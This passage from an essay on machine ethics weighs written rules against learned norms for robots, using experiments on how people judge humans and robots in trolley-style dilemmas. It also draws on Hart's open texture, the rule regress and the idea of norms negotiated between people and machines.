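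Even if people succeed because they combine explicit and implicit norms, their example would show only that a hybrid design can work. People multiply by combining memorised tables with a written procedure, but a pocket calculator multiplies well with a procedure alone. To show that a hybrid is the best design, researchers would have to compare it with a system that uses only rules and one that uses only learned norms, on the same tasks and with similar amounts of training and computation. The agents described so far show that various combinations work, but few of the tests make that comparison.

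### Whether people want the same norms from robots

People may also demand different things of artificial agents than of humans, which would undermine the claim that both face the same demands. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues first compared moral judgments of humans and robots in 2015, in two online experiments with 316 people. In their story, a train with failed brakes is about to kill four miners. Depending on the version, a repairman or an advanced repair robot can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* summarises the results. People considered the sacrifice more permissible for the robot than for the human, and far fewer called it wrong when the robot made it. They blamed the human considerably more for acting than for not acting, but blamed the robot almost equally for either.

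Malle and Scheutz describe three follow-up experiments in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* Participants rated blame on a slider from no blame to the most blame possible. The table shows how much more they blamed an agent for sacrificing one miner than for letting four die, so a negative number means they blamed it more for doing nothing.

| Experiment | Participants in the experiment | Human | Robot |
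|---|---|---|---|
| 1: pictures, neutral wording | 633 | +20.1 | −7.4 |
| 2: pictures | 941 | +18.1 | +13.4 |
| 3: text only | 423 | +30.7 | 0 |
| 3: one picture | (same experiment) | +17.7 | −5.1 |

The robot in the pictures looked mechanical. In the first experiment, the effect disappeared when the story described directing the train "toward the single miner", and the second experiment failed to replicate the effect. The third experiment's evidence is also weaker than it appears. Malle and Scheutz report p = .031 for the text-only version, but their test statistic corresponds to about .06 in the usual two-sided test, and the result with a picture has p = .08.

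People blamed a human-looking robot in roughly the same pattern as they blamed a human, which Malle and Scheutz take as a sign that appearance matters. But in the first experiment the difference between the two robots was not significant (p = .11). None of the three experiments found a reliable difference between human and robot in what people called morally wrong.

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, used the same dilemma with 1,002 American adults and preregistered their main analyses. They also asked about the robot's engineers.

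| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People's answers about the repairman and the robot did not differ significantly on either question. Mentioning the engineers made people less willing to approve of the sacrifice, although some comparisons with the repairman were not statistically significant. Chen and Xie suggest that people may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or to giving such decisions to a machine at all.

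About a quarter of the people who called diverting the train impermissible still said it should be diverted. Malle's notation gives each action a single value, so it could not represent both answers.

*Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) distinguishes judgements about what an agent should do from judgements about how much blame it deserves afterwards, which resolves some of the apparent conflict. According to Chen and Xie, thirteen studies that Malle's group reported in 2025 found that people apply similar norms to humans and robots in dilemmas of this kind, but blame humans less for doing nothing. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz) also found the same norms but different blame in three studies of a national security dilemma. Komatsu and colleagues report that people in both Japan and the United States blame robots more than humans for failing to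 intervene. In their first Japanese experiment, 16.3% of participants asked to judge the robot rejected it as a target of moral judgement, compared with an average of 32% in earlier American studies.

Outside these train dilemmas, the norms themselves seem to differ for humans and robots. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments with 3,752 people in which a rescuer had to choose between saving one innocent victim and saving two people who had caused the accident. Participants judged a robot more favourably if it saved the innocent person. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* adds that they accepted either choice from a human lifeguard, which makes saving the innocent person a prescription for robots but only a permission for human lifeguards. It also reports that people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but reject the same decision from a machine.

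People gave these answers in response to short stories about imaginary robots, and they may change their minds once they have lived with real ones. But if the difference over medication is real, a care robot that learned its norms by watching good nurses would learn to do something that patients would not accept from a robot. A hybrid architecture would not solve this problem, because the problem is what the robot learns. Designers would have to ask people specifically about robots, and word the questions in several ways, since a few words about the victim or the engineers can change the answers.

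### What written rules leave out

According to the rival argument, people follow many norms they cannot state. Designers write rule sets from the norms people can state, so those rule sets omit many of the norms people follow.

There is good evidence that people follow some norms they cannot state, such as those that distinguish means from side effects, but nobody knows how many. Researchers could estimate this better by recording the norms people follow on an ordinary day and testing whether a newcomer could follow each one from those people's description of it.

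The claim about designers is easier to reject, because someone else may be able to write down a norm that its followers cannot state. An office manager may write down only what she can put into words, but an outside analyst can infer a rule from behaviour, as linguists did for adjective order and sociologists did for turn-taking in conversation. Algorithms can do some of this too. The inferred rule may be only a rough summary if people are relying on remembered cases.

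Two arguments from philosophy suggest that written rules would fall short even if the analyst did everything right. The first comes from H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), which argues that general rules have an *open texture*, meaning that their words have clear cases and doubtful ones. Under the rule "no vehicles in the park", a car is clearly a vehicle, but a child's electric toy car may or may not be. The people who made the rule did not think of toy cars, so they never decided how much quiet they would give up for the children's pleasure. Somebody has to make that choice when a toy car turns up. An analyst who studied every past decision by the park keepers would not find the answer, because nobody has settled it yet.

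This limit applies to learned norms as well as rules. A network trained on the keepers' past decisions would give a verdict on the toy car, perhaps confidently, even though nobody had weighed the children's play against quiet in the park. A keeper who reads the written rule can at least see that it is unclear whether "vehicle" covers the toy car, and ask the council. Open texture is therefore a reason to give someone the authority to decide new cases, however the machine stores its norms.

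The other argument is a regress, which goes back at least to Kant and which many readers also find in Wittgenstein:

1. To apply a rule, an agent must judge that the case falls under it.
2. If that judgement takes a second rule, the agent must judge that the case falls under the second rule.
3. The same is true of every further rule.
4. No agent can consult an endless series of rules, so at some point it must apply one without consulting another.

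Suppose the council adds that anything with wheels and a motor counts as a vehicle. The keeper must then decide whether the council meant to include a pram with a small electric motor that helps it uphill. Another definition would raise the same kind of question about something else.

The regress shows that no agent can act only by consulting rules, but it doesn't show that the last step requires anything like human judgement. A ticket barrier can apply the rule "no valid ticket, no entry" with a scanner and a motor because its designers have replaced "valid ticket" with a pattern that the scanner can detect, so it also shuts out a passenger whose valid ticket got wet. No simple detector is enough for a norm such as "don't make unsuitable jokes at a funeral", and a machine needs learned know-how to tell what is unsuitable.

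So the argument about the limits of rules, once it includes the regress, leads to something close to a hybrid of a written rule and a learned ability to tell when it applies. Sometimes that ability contains no norm. For example, a network can learn to recognise motor vehicles without learning how to behave in parks. But recognising that a customer may ask for a clean spoon without queueing takes some understanding of what queues are for, which is already part of the norm.

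### Why keep written rules

Even if a machine needs learned know-how anyway, the best reason to also give it written rules is that people can teach, question, check and change them. This reason doesn't depend on how human minds work. Suppose a care robot has the rule "Don't tell visitors what medicine the patient takes." The hospital can teach the same rule to new nurses and to robots of a different make. The patient can read it and object that her sister ought to know, and if the hospital agrees, it can add the exception that afternoon. An inspector can compare the rule with a record of what the robot said.

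Doing any of this is much harder with a norm that exists only in a network's connections. The patient cannot object to a norm she has never seen, at least until the robot has said the wrong thing. If engineers retrain the network to make an exception for her sister, they may also change how the robot treats other visitors.

These advantages depend on the written rule governing what the robot does. The vacuum robot left broken glass on the floor because of a setting that was not in its list of norms, and in *NormGym*, language models that were told a norm still failed some of their tests. An inspector therefore has to test the robot's behaviour as well as read its rules. Editing the text may also do little if the learned part of the system keeps responding in the old way.

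Writing a rule down does not make it legitimate either. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* summarises an article by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov. They argue that where people reasonably disagree about morality, choosing an AI's values by crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, or writing a constitution does not give enough justification or political legitimacy to what the system produces. Publishing the rule at least lets people see what they might disagree with. Chen and Xie's results suggest that people may then object more, since approval fell when the story mentioned the engineers. Chen and Xie did not tell participants whether the engineers had written rules or trained the robot on data, but they think people may judge written instructions more strictly because such instructions seem more deliberate.

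A rule can also be easy to inspect and still lead to bad decisions if the machine follows only its wording. Arnold and Scheutz (2023) argue that earlier proposals for giving machines norms, whether based on logic or data, have not dealt with the "spirit of a norm", which rigid interpretation often misses. They think making that spirit explicit can be critical. For the care robot, the hospital might add that the rule exists to let the patient decide who knows about her illness. The robot would then have a reason to answer a visitor she has asked it to inform. It can still be unclear how a stated purpose applies, as Hart's toy car shows, but the robot and the inspector can reason from it.

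### Norms settled between people and machines

Both arguments assume that the norms exist before the machine is introduced, and that the designer's task is to put them into it. Arnold and Scheutz (2022), in *Extended Norms*, question this. They start from the philosophical idea of an extended mind, in which thinking can include things outside the head, such as a notebook used as memory. In their view, norms are similarly "extended" systems that depend on cues in the surroundings and on what agents do when they apply them. People and machines may have to negotiate what counts as a normative context, and what a norm requires within it, as they work together.

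A delivery robot carrying blood samples and a porter wheeling equipment to a ward might meet in a narrow hospital corridor. The hospital's rule is that urgent deliveries go first, but neither knows how urgent the other's errand is. The robot slows down, the porter waves it through, and the next time they meet, the robot goes first without waiting. They have settled who goes first in a way that neither the hospital's rules nor the robot's training specified. *Making Place for Social Norms in the Design of Human-Robot Interaction* similarly describes social norms as regulating interaction in real time through people's changing information about one another's attention, intentions and emotions.

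Before it enters the corridor, the robot still has to be able to recognise a wave, know that slowing down invites one, and be able to remember the result. Arnold and Scheutz's argument therefore supports a limit on what designers can store in advance better than it would support the claim that machines need no stored norms. Their proposal is compatible with a hybrid design as long as the agent can treat some of its norms as unfinished and ask, signal or wait when it is unsure.

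Negotiation also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. The porter may have waved the robot through because he was tired or thought he had no choice, and a patient in bed is even less able to bargain with a machine. If the robot treats that wave as standing permission, it could delay urgent equipment for weeks. The hospital could limit this risk by having the robot record how it interpreted the wave and letting porters check and correct the record. The robot would then have to put into words an arrangement that the porter never stated.
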